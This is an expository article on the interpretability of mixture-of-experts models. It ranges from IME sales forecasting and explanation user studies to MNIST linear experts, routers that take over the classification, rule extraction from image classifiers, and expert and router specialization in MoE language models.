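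The main task was to forecast daily sales at 1,115 stores of the retailer Rossmann. Each record has 30 features, including the number of customers, whether the store is open and the distance to a competitor. IME uses twenty experts, either linear models or soft decision trees. A soft tree sends each input down both branches of every test, with weights that depend on the input. It is therefore a small mixture of experts itself, much like the trees of gates that Jordan and Jacobs built, but with constants at the leaves.

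### How the experts and the gate learn

During training, the gate gives each expert a probability wᵢ. At prediction time the gate is hard and picks the most probable expert. The main training loss for a record with true sales y is, up to a constant,

−log Σ wᵢ exp(−(y − fᵢ)²/2).

This follows the 1991 design by Jacobs and colleagues. Further terms in the training objective penalize leaving an expert almost unused, reward differences between the experts' outputs, and penalize switching experts between consecutive records. Another term trains the gate to forecast sales by itself, although the finished model doesn't use those forecasts. After training the experts and gate together, the researchers freeze the experts and train the gate further.

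Unlike the experts, the gate receives each expert's latest error as well as the 30 features, because the relation between features and sales tends to persist from one time step to the next.

### Where the accuracy came from

The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecasting error. Lower is better.

| Model | Linear experts | Soft-tree experts |
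|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1,499 | 1,181 |
| Twenty experts, linear gate | 1,299 | 821 |
| Twenty experts, neural gate | 671 | 548 |

A plain neural network reached 458, and three kinds of boosted trees scored between 491 and 568.

With linear experts, going from one formula to twenty with a readable linear gate lowered the error by 201. Replacing that gate with a neural network lowered it by another 627, about three quarters of the total gain. These differences are too big to be noise, since the reported uncertainty on each mixture's error is at most 97. The experts are equally readable with either gate, so inspecting only the experts would not show why the version with the neural network has half the error.

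Soft trees depended less on the neural gate. The linear gate accounted for 360 of the total gain of 633, and the neural gate added the remaining 273. This may be because a soft tree already contains its own gates, so the outer gate contributes less.

Using twenty experts does not by itself guarantee a lower error. The researchers trained the linear version with two routing methods from large neural networks, again using one expert per prediction, and got errors of 1,575 and 2,840, both higher than that of a single linear model. IME's own training also depends heavily on the term that discourages switching. Without it, the error with a linear gate rose from 1,299 to 1,482, which removes nearly all the benefit of the extra nineteen formulas.

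On other data, a readable gate worked about as well as a neural one. For predicting credit scores, *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* reports an RMSE of 3.370 for two soft trees with a linear gate and 3.380 with a neural gate, compared with 4.344 for a single regression and 3.324 for a neural network. A linear gate was also no less accurate overall in forecasting electricity use, temperature and transformer readings. But in some of these problems, a mixture had less room to improve on a single model. For electricity use a day ahead, a single linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.167, compared with 0.158 for either mixture.

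The researchers also tried a compromise for the Rossmann data, in which a pretrained neural network serves as an additional expert. A first gate, also a neural network, routes each record either to the pretrained network or to the readable experts. The best version sent 43% of records to soft trees and had an error of 452, slightly better than the pretrained network alone. For those records, a reader can see how the trees calculated the forecast, but not why the first gate sent the records to them.

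### Thirty-one numbers or 1,589

A linear model of the Rossmann data has 31 numbers, one for each of the 30 features and a constant. Twenty such experts have 620. If the linear gate takes all 30 features and the 20 errors as inputs, it would need 19 formulas, one fewer than there are experts, with 51 numbers each, which adds 969. The fully readable version would then have 1,589 numbers, about 51 times as many as one linear model, and its error is 13% lower than that model's.

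This hard gate doesn't shorten the calculation as hard gates normally do, because finding the experts' latest errors requires running all twenty on the previous record and comparing their forecasts with the actual sales. A person starting from scratch would use all 1,589 numbers. The forecast also depends on more than today's features, because two identical records can go to different experts if the earlier errors differ.

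The paper prints a much smaller example for electricity use, with two experts and three past readings. Call the readings a, b and c, from the most recent to the oldest, and the experts' latest errors e₁ and e₂. After subtracting one gate score from the other, the rule is to use the first expert if

0.82c − 0.02a − 0.08b + 0.15e₁ − 0.11e₂ > 0.

The first expert's forecast is −0.049a − 0.29b + 1.17c, and the second's is −0.081a − 0.23b + 1.13c.

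One can read this model completely, and two things about it are surprising. First, a larger error by either expert makes the gate more likely to choose that expert next time. Second, the choice matters little. If all three readings are 1, the experts' forecasts are 0.831 and 0.819, so a reader could drop the gate and one of the experts and lose very little.

Nobody could go through the Rossmann version this way in a few minutes. The researchers concede that, compared with a single interpretable model, IME's explanations "might be harder to interpret since they involve an n-way classification" before the chosen expert's formula. This understates the difficulty for n = 20, but it is fair for their smaller models, such as one that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. That model has 20 features, two linear experts and a linear gate, which gives it 63 numbers, compared with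 21 for a single linear model. It ranked a randomly chosen customer who left above a randomly chosen customer who stayed 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the single model.

Reading the individual experts can still be useful when the whole model is too hard to understand. In one test on artificial data, the right answer was x₁ for some records, x₂ for others and x₃ for the rest. A neural gate correctly sent most of the x₁ records to the first expert, but that expert's largest weight was on x₂, a mistake anyone could spot by looking at its coefficients.

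### Fifteen participants and 77 forecasts

To test whether the explanations helped people, the researchers asked 15 participants about a total of 77 Rossmann samples. Participants saw a record and an explanation of a model's forecast, and could consult the training data. They then predicted whether a given change to the record would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it the same.

One explanation showed the expert chosen by IME's linear gate for that record. The other gave SHAP values for a plain neural network. Participants were right 69% of the time with the expert's explanation and 42% with SHAP, or about 53 and 32 answers out of 77. Guessing among three options would give about 26 correct answers, so the SHAP result could be luck.

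The 27-point gap is large for such a small study, which compared two different models as well as two kinds of explanation. The neural network's response to changes may be more complicated, whatever explanation comes with it. Participants were better at predicting the readable version of IME, which uses linear experts, but its sales forecasts have nearly three times the network's error.

The question also suits a linear expert, because its coefficients show directly whether raising a feature raises the forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values are a poor guide to this. A neural network's gradient would have been a fairer comparison on this task.

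Participants saw one record at a time with its expert already chosen, and considered a change to that record. This tests whether people can use a local explanation, and it seems they often can. A test of the whole mixture would hide the gate's choice and ask participants to make forecasts for new records, or to say which kinds of stores get which formula. They would then have to deal with the 969 numbers in the gate. Even in the actual test, the displayed coefficients would have been misleading if a change moved the record into another expert's region.

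The study had no condition in which people saw the model's forecasts without any explanation, so we can't tell how much the expert's formula added to common sense about shops, such as that more customers usually mean more sales. *Evaluating Explainable AI* was designed to isolate the effect of explanations and collected over 2,100 responses. LIME explanations improved people's predictions of a model's output for tabular data, both on new inputs and after changes to an input. Explanations that use prototypes, or typical examples, improved predictions after changes to an input for both tables and text.

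Participants in the IME study also said which explanation they trusted more, choosing IME's for 87% of the samples and SHAP's for 6.5%. This is weaker evidence than their predictions, because people can trust an explanation without being able to use it.

### How quickly people lose track

Larger experiments give some idea of how well people would cope with an entire mixture. Of the 930 participants in the worksheet study by Slack and colleagues, 594 got both the original and the changed output right for the decision tree, 425 for the logistic regression and 337 for the neural network. Some people spent more than half an hour on the neural network.

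Accuracy clearly fell as calculations grew longer for the trees, but not for the other two kinds of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of lengths may have been too narrow to show a trend, or that some participants never understood the task. They also cite experiments on rule sets by Lage and colleagues, with a total of 900 participants, in which more complicated rules slowed people down without significantly affecting accuracy. Length is therefore an imperfect guide to difficulty. But calculating a single score of the Rossmann gate takes 50 multiplications and 50 additions, about the length at which participants began to fail consistently on neural networks, and a forecast requires twenty scores.

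Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose four experiments on apartment prices had 3,800 participants in all, found that seeing a formula can also distract people from the case in front of them. Their two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, the model predicts $1,516,000, which is far too high because hardly anybody wants three bathrooms with one bedroom. Participants who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct this prediction than those who saw only its output. In a later experiment, participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. They suspect that the extra numbers kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms.

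Unusual records are a particular worry for mixtures because the gate may send them to an expert trained on quite different cases. A reader who focuses on that expert's coefficients may not ask whether it is the right expert for the record.

These experiments are also a reason for caution in interpreting the 87% who trusted IME. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the two-feature model's predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with lower prices.

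Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure which features make a formula hard to read. They wrote separate questions for simulatability and decomposability and collected 334 responses, each with eight questions. A typical simulatability question asks for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (the answer is −41). A decomposability question might ask whether a formula is always defined and bounded as one variable moves through an interval.

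Virgolin and colleagues merged the answers to both kinds of question, assuming both measured interpretability equally well. Their results therefore can't show whether a formula might do well on one kind and badly on the other. Lipton defines decomposability by the meaning of each piece, but the decomposability questions asked what a formula does over an interval, which is closer to asking about the whole function.

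From the merged answers they fitted a score, which combines the share of correct answers with people's confidence in them:

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5k.

Here ℓ is the number of symbols in the formula, n is the number of operations, m is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic (powers, roots, sines and cosines), and k is the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations directly follows another. The equation accounts for roughly half the variation in the data. It fits the common impression that a long sum is easier to read than a short formula with nested functions.

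The equation gives the earlier two-line mixture, written as x + 10/(1 + e^(x − 5)), a score of 71.0 and the expert x + 10 a score of 78.0. The mixture scores only seven points lower, even though it falls where both of its experts rise. The score depends on the symbols in the written formula, and no count of symbols can detect this reversal, because it comes from how the terms change together.

### Gates that people can read

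One response to an unreadable gate is to limit how many features it uses. The mixture of decision trees by Brüggenjürgen and colleagues can use a gate with two features, which has three numbers per formula. With twenty experts, such a gate would have 57 numbers, compared with 969 in the Rossmann gate. Users can choose the two features themselves, perhaps picking ones they know well, or let the software rank the features by importance.

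A linear gate also makes up for a weakness of trees. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary between two classes. The gate can represent that boundary with a single straight line, and the trees on either side can stay small.

The method trains the gate gradually. Suppose the gate gives three trees weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a record, and the trees assign probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. Multiplying each weight by its tree's probability and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives target weights of 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. An ordinary linear regression then finds a change to the gate's coefficients that moves its weights toward these targets. The method retrains the trees with the new weights and repeats the process. Because the gate stays linear, it can match the targets only as closely as straight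 boundaries allow.

This limit would matter for the Rossmann data. A linear gate with 50 inputs already missed most of the improvement that a neural gate achieved with linear experts. A linear gate with only two of those inputs is a special case of the 50-input gate, so it could fit the training data no better. Restricting the gate makes sense where simple regions suit the problem, as the credit-score result suggests they sometimes do.

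Chatterjee and colleagues mix different kinds of experts behind their linear gate because an expert of the right shape can cover a region that a tree would need many splits to cover. The linear classifiers among them don't produce probabilities, so the method converts their scores into probabilities before combining them with the other experts' outputs.

A reader of this mixture has to understand trees, linear classifiers and quadratic discriminants, which have curved boundaries. For two classes and eight features, a quadratic discriminant has 45 coefficients, compared with 9 for a linear classifier. Chatterjee and colleagues report accuracy competitive with random forests and with mixtures of trees alone. The case for using several kinds of expert therefore depends largely on whether it helps to see which kind suits which region.

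Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, restrict what the gate outputs and leave the gate itself a neural network. Their design, InterpretCC, comes in two versions. One selects a few features for each input and passes only those to a predicting network. The other sorts the features into groups that people have named, such as a student's effort or regularity, and gives each group its own expert:

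F(x) = Σ Gᵢ(x) fᵢ(features in group i).

If Gᵢ(x) is zero, expert i is not used. The experts are also neural networks, so the only readable part is the list of selected features or groups and their weights. This list is often short. For example, when predicting whether students would pass an online course, the first version used only about 10% of the 45 features for each student. Across eight datasets, the two versions matched or beat ordinary neural networks in 15 of 16 comparisons.

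Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers explanations of predictions about four students and asked them to rate four designs from 1 to 5. The version that selects features scored highest overall, at 3.78, followed by the version with groups at 3.41, a self-explaining neural network at 3.38 and an additive model at 3.20. The version with groups came last for completeness, meaning enough detail to understand why the model made its prediction. The teachers gave opinions rather than predicting outputs, so their ratings can't be compared directly with the 69% for IME.

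InterpretCC's gate uses all of a student's features to choose the experts, even when the chosen experts use only regularity and video watching. An explanation that lists those two as the only features the model used would therefore be incomplete. Suppose the gate selects regularity for students who post often in the forum and effort for those who don't. Forum activity then affects the prediction without appearing on the list. An applicant's age could affect the lender's model through its gate in the same way.

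Swamy and colleagues deliberately made the gate a black box to keep explanations short. They argue that a teacher can act on knowing which features the model used, but not on knowing why it selected them. Knowing the features helps a teacher decide what to discuss with a student today, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of the advice, because a student who follows it will have different feature values next week, and the gate may then select other groups of features.

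## Digit recognition with a router that did the classifying

A powerful enough gate that receives the whole input can work out the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of expert. Elazar and Taylor (2022), in *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability*, ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce the results of *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* on images. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

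Their experts are linear. An expert has one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits, and it predicts the digit with the highest score. The weights for one digit form a grid the size of the image, so a person can view an expert as a row of ten small pictures, with positive weights in red and negative ones in blue.

The router is a deep image-recognition network that turns each image into a code of plus and minus ones. Each possible code stands for one expert, so a code of length 4 gives 2⁴ = 16 experts. A second network, the decoder, generates the expert's weights from the code. The design is a compromise between storing a short list of experts and generating separate coefficients for every input.

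### Experts that ignored the image

Elazar and Taylor first trained a model with 16 experts for accuracy, plus a penalty on large weights. Each expert ended up giving one digit as its answer for every image. Background pixels have the value −1 in their data, and each expert had strongly negative weights on those pixels for one digit, so their product added a large positive amount to that digit's score. The router recognised the digit and picked an expert that always gave that answer, which Elazar and Taylor call cheating.

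A person could read all 16 experts in a few minutes and correctly describe each one in three words, such as "always answers 4". But these descriptions wouldn't explain how the model tells a 4 from a 9.

The training objective allows the router to do the classifying because it compares only the mixture's final output with the correct label. If each expert always answers the same digit, the mixture is correct whenever the router picks an expert with the right digit. A deep network can do that for about 99% of MNIST images, so experts that look at the image can hardly improve the result. Requiring each expert to produce the whole answer, as Jacobs and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because an expert that always answers 4 meets that requirement and is always correct if the router sends it only 4s.

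Constant experts also work only for tasks with few possible answers. Sixteen are enough to cover all ten digits, but twenty constant experts could produce only twenty different sales forecasts, so the neural gate that improved the Rossmann forecasts can't have worked in exactly this way.

### Passing on the answer through one pixel

Explanation software can fail in the same way. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined methods that train a selector network, which picks the important features of each input, together with a predictor network, which sees only those features. When one such method could select only one pixel of each MNIST image, the predictor still got 96% of the digits right. The selector had recognised the digit, and the predictor had learned which pixel positions stood for which digits.

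Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective favors this behavior. The best solution selects at most one feature per input when the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected. They also proved that such methods leave out features that affect only which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts death. The explanation could then show the scan and omit the blood test, much as InterpretCC can omit forum activity.

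Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this into a general test. An explanation encodes the answer if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label, even for someone who already knows those features' values. In their example, *a*, *b* and *c* are coin flips. The label matches *a* 90% of the time if *c* = 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time if *c* = 0. An explanation shows *a* in the first case and *b* in the second, but never *c*. Someone who uses the displayed value as a prediction will be right 90% of the time. But *a* alone, without knowing whether the explanation selected it, matches the label only 70% of the time. The other 20 points come from *c*, which the choice of feature reveals.

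Two common methods of scoring explanations give this explanation the highest score. They test whether the omitted features can still predict the label, and here they can't, because c is useless without the value it points to.

### A linear router for each expert

Chatterjee and colleagues note that researchers who work on mixtures often criticize neural routers. Elazar and Taylor kept theirs but also gave each expert its own linear router, which computes a single score from the pixels. An additional loss trains the linear router to output 1 for an image that the neural router sent to that expert, and 0 for a randomly chosen image that it sent elsewhere. The loss also pushes the neural router toward decisions that a linear formula can reproduce.

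After training, Elazar and Taylor can run the decoder on every possible code, store all the resulting experts and linear routers, and discard the neural networks. They call this explicit mode. For a new image, the model computes every linear router's score, keeps the eight highest, converts them into weights with the softmax function, and blends the outputs of those eight experts. Training includes an additional loss that penalizes errors in this mode.

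With these losses, the 16 experts specialized in different handwriting styles. For example, one handled digits that slant left and another those that slant right. The experts now had to tell the digits apart themselves.

Agreement between the routers may not be what prevented the cheating. A linear formula can pick out most 4s, so a neural router that sorts images by digit could still roughly agree with linear ones. But in explicit mode, a model with 16 constant experts would have to classify images using only 16 linear formulas, which limits its accuracy. Such a model would also be easier to interpret, because the routers' weights would show how it distinguishes the digits.

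Elazar and Taylor's experiments removing one loss at a time support this reading. With 16 experts, removing the agreement loss lowered explicit-mode accuracy only from 96.46% to 96.43%, a difference of three test images. With 65,536 experts, it lowered accuracy from 98.82% to 97.74%, while removing the explicit-mode loss instead lowered it to 93.31%.

### Sixteen experts or 65,536

Longer codes give more experts and higher accuracy. The last column counts the pictures a reader would have to look at, which is ten per expert plus one for its linear router.

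| Experts | Accuracy with neural router | Accuracy in explicit mode | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.63% | 96.46% | 176 |
| 256 | 98.10% | 98.32% | 2,816 |
| 4,096 | 98.44% | 98.48% | 45,056 |
| 65,536 | 98.76% | 98.82% | 720,896 |
| No limit | 99.41% | – | No limit |

In the last row, the code consists of continuous numbers, so every image can have its own expert. There is no explicit mode because nobody can store an unlimited list of experts.

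Elazar and Taylor take the similar accuracies in the two middle columns as a sign that the neural router learned interpretable decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can make equally few mistakes and still route images differently. The neural router uses one expert per image while explicit mode blends eight, and the training rewarded each mode separately for accuracy.

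They also use these results to argue that global and local interpretability are two ends of one scale. With few experts, a person can inspect them all and understand the whole model. As the number of experts grows, each covers a smaller region, until it explains only a single input. On this account, accuracy conflicts with global but not local interpretability. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) similarly vary the number of formulas to trade accuracy against interpretability, and treat the kind of formula as a second design choice.

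By this standard, the model with 65,536 experts isn't readable, even though each expert is. There are more experts than training images, so the finished neural router sends no training image to at least 5,536 of them. At one minute per expert, inspecting them all would take 1,092 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the smallest version. The reader would still have to work out which eight experts apply to a new image. Calculating one explicit-mode prediction takes about 51 million multiplications, or more than a year and a half at Lipton's rate of one per second. Even the version with 16 experts would take about 21 hours, so a person can't understand it by simulating it, only by looking at the pictures.

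A more basic problem with the scale is that the number of experts measures how long the reading takes, but not how much the reader learns. The first model also had only 16 experts, all constant, and inspecting them revealed almost nothing. Understanding every expert explains the model everywhere only if the reader also knows where each one applies.

Keeping the model small reduces its accuracy. In explicit mode, the version with 16 experts misclassified 354 test images, while the unlimited model misclassified 59. Elazar and Taylor also trained a plainer design, with 16 stored linear experts and 16 stored linear routers trained directly, without any neural network. It misclassified only 244 test images, an accuracy of 97.56%. With 65,536 experts, this design overfitted, scoring 99.99% on the training images but 98.19% on the test images.

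A single expert from a large set can still help explain how the model classifies a particular image. For one image of an 8, the chosen expert's weights for the digit 3 showed that erasing the left sides of both loops would turn the image into a 3. This explanation holds as long as the router sends the altered image to the same expert. The model with 65,536 experts and the unlimited one used very similar experts for the same images, so many of the 65,536 may be near-copies. Grouping similar experts could considerably reduce how much someone has to read to understand the model.

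### How other gates divide the work

Krishnamurthy and Watkins had described the constant-expert problem a year earlier in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, as a case in which "the gate does all the classification". They wanted to know whether gates divide inputs in a meaningful way, so that an engineer could trace a mistake to the gate or to a particular expert. On an artificial problem with six clusters of points, two linear experts divided the clusters neatly between them. On MNIST, a mixture with five neural experts used only three, and sent some 7s and 9s to one expert and some to another. When they added pictures of clothes, one expert received both sandals and the digit 4.

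The digits could be divided more tidily. Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained each of five experts on a different pair of digits, then trained a gate to choose among them, and the gate learned the pairs. In a follow-up, *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023), Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner froze this gate, trained new experts behind it, and got a test error of 8%, compared with 12% for new experts behind a gate from ordinary joint training. The untidy division was therefore not needed for accuracy. It more likely arose because an expert that happens to learn quickly gets more of the data, which leaves the others with too little to learn from.

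However, when the digits are divided neatly among the experts, the gate does most of the classifying. It decides which of five pairs an image belongs to, and the expert only chooses between two digits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the digit. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits of information, and the choice among five experts can supply at most 2.32. In their MNIST mixtures, it supplied 2.02 bits with ordinary training and up to 2.30 with their improvements. That left the experts to resolve 39% of the uncertainty in the first case and as little as 31% in the second.

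They count a higher figure as better because the experts then share the work evenly. Al-Shedivat and colleagues rewarded the opposite, and the choice of formula does not settle which is better. Their goal makes more sense for someone who hopes to learn from the experts. A router with ten constant experts would score close to perfect if even sharing were the goal. Dividing images by slant is more informative than dividing them by digit, because the experts' weights then have to show how the digits differ.

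Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested gates on artificial tasks where the correct division of work among experts is known. Each example came with the number of the rule that produced its answer, such as a particular weighted sum of two inputs, and each model had one expert per rule. Even so, jointly trained mixtures often specialized poorly. In one case, an expert was never active while another covered two rules. Mixtures with the correct routing built in performed better, especially on tasks with many rules.

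*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves a more favourable result, that under certain conditions a router learns with high probability to send each cluster of data to experts suited to it. The proof assumes a training procedure that updates the router in a separate stage, after an initial exploration stage. This separation may avoid the early competition for data that Krishnamurthy and Watkins observed.

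A neural gate can also find a meaningful division on its own when its choice of expert can't convey the answer. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained mixtures of experts to redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A choice among 23 experts conveys less than 5 bits, far too little to describe a drawing, so experts with constant outputs would do badly. The gate formed groups such as horizontal pencils, vertical pencils and different styles of cat. With seven experts, the reconstruction error was 15.7, compared with 16.6 when the researchers assigned one expert to each of the five labels. But about half of the experts stayed inactive, and the active ones were neural networks, so a person could see what each was for but not how it worked.

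### Carving rules out of a black box

In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) replace a trained image classifier piece by piece. They first translate each image into named concepts, such as "grey legs" for a bird. A selector then sends some images to an expert that applies logical rules to these concepts. The rest go to a residual network, which learns what the expert couldn't explain. The procedure repeats on the residual until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%.

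The resulting rules can be specific. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert used a solid belly pattern, another a multicoloured back and a third grey legs. A single rule-based model, by contrast, used the same concepts for every picture of the species.

With six experts and 200 bird species, the choice of expert can't determine the species on its own. Ghosh and colleagues also checked that the concepts mattered by setting the ten most important ones to zero. This lowered accuracy by 53% in one version, compared with 28% and 42% for two single-model alternatives. Zeroing the concepts wouldn't have changed the outputs of constant experts, although it might still have affected the routing.

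On the bird images, the original classifier was 88% accurate and the experts were 86% accurate, but the experts' figure covers only the 90% of images they accepted. With the residual included, accuracy was 84%, which implies that the residual classified roughly two thirds of its images correctly. These were the hardest images, and the original classifier also did poorly on them. The rules therefore don't cover the images for which a user would probably most want an explanation.

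The selectors are neural networks too. An image reaches the fourth expert only if three selectors have rejected it, and the fourth expert's rules don't explain those rejections. The rules also take the concepts as given, although a model has to detect them in the image first.

Researchers could still find a fault by reading the rules. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which the background usually matched the bird. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land. For one misclassified waterbird, the extracted rule included the concept "forest". After the researchers removed the background information from the classifier and extracted new rules, accuracy was about 90% for waterbirds on either background.

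## Experts and routers in large language models

In the sales and digit models, the experts were readable and the gate was often a neural network. Mixture-of-experts language models reverse this arrangement, with a router that is a set of linear formulas and experts that are neural networks with millions of weights each. The design is now standard. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs on one ranking site all used it.

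### From a token to a weighted sum

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state for each token. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix of weights, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into mixing weights, and adds up the weighted outputs:

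y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the chosen experts.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer keeps two. Applying the softmax function to the top two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models apply it to all four scores and then drop the lower two, which leaves weights of 0.64 and 0.24. These don't add up to 1, so the output need not lie between the outputs of the two experts. Either way, the gate is partly soft, because a small change to x may shift weight smoothly between the two chosen experts, and partly hard, because such a change may instead suddenly replace one of them with a third.

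Developers like this design because each token uses only a fraction of the model's weights. Here are three open models that researchers have studied closely:

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Possible choices in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

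An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and about 6.3 million weights, so nobody could work out its output by hand. Calling such an expert interpretable means that a short description fits what it responds to or what it does, which is a weaker claim than calling a straight line or a small decision tree interpretable. The router is much smaller, a linear formula with 131,072 weights per layer. It still isn't readable, because its inputs are the unnamed components of hidden states that all the earlier layers helped to produce.

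### Fewer concepts per neuron

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, a later layer measures how far the neurons' activity points in its direction. The result is 1 if only that concept is present and −½ if only one of the others is, and a ReLU turns the −½ into 0. But if two concepts are present at once, the result for each is only ½. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

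An expert that receives only some of the tokens might have fewer concepts to store, so more of those concepts could each have their own neuron. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this idea in *The Expert Strikes Back* on 12 models, some with experts and others dense, meaning that every token passes through the same network in each layer. They chose 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, ordinary text and the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activity of just a few neurons. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

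In the experts, a single neuron often did about as well as 64 neurons together, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, scored higher than a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Sparser routing also went with better scores. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did better than comparable dense models but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

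Two design choices favour the experts. First, Herbst and colleagues reported only the best expert in the best layer for each concept. That gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144, while a dense model has one network per layer. Second, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. Starting from 5,000 samples per concept, an average Qwen3 expert would receive about 312, with about 78 of those used for testing. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples is likely to be partly luck, and luck matters more when there are more experts with fewer samples each. This may account for some of the trend with sparser routing.

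The probes therefore show that, for most of these concepts, some expert has a neuron that picks out the concept among the tokens that expert receives. This doesn't imply that most neurons in most experts have a single meaning.

### One-sentence labels for experts

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they found the 20 passages in which its weighted output gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) was largest. They gave a language model these passages, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most at those points, and asked for a one-sentence description of the expert. To check the description, they had a language model use it to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were.

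Most descriptions scored above 0.8, and many were narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical word endings such as *-amine*, and a Qwen3 expert deals with Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in small tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

They also used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to write new test sentences. For instance, one expert should act on the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer. Only eight experts are active at a time, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. But a random choice of eight experts from 64 would include it only 12.5% of the time, so the labels do help predict routing. The control result is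 weaker. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, while a random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time.

### When the router chooses an expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied the router's choices directly in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The gpt-oss-20b dictionary has 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active for each token. Many features have a simple description, such as "electronic component names".

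An expert gets chosen if its score sᵢ(x) beats a threshold τᵢ(x). In a layer that chooses four experts, the threshold is the fourth-highest score among the other experts. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature adds to the margin

mᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) − τᵢ(x),

and took the 20 features that best explained each expert's selection. A language model described the features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

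If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If its features were random, they would fall into about 16.6 of the 50 clusters on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). In the deepest layer tested in each model, the actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, about two thirds of the way from one cluster to a random assortment. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, the router uses the same expert for words about bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and diodes and resistors.

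Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, also given for superposition in neurons, is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference. The second is that training penalizes routers for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router can use all the experts about equally only by splitting each topic among them. The second explanation seems less likely to matter for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens must cover many topics.

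The exact number of clusters depends on how finely the descriptions are sorted, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. "Closing brackets in LaTeX" and "closing brackets in Python" might be put in different clusters even if the expert does the same thing for both. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens with similar meanings or tokens that need similar processing.

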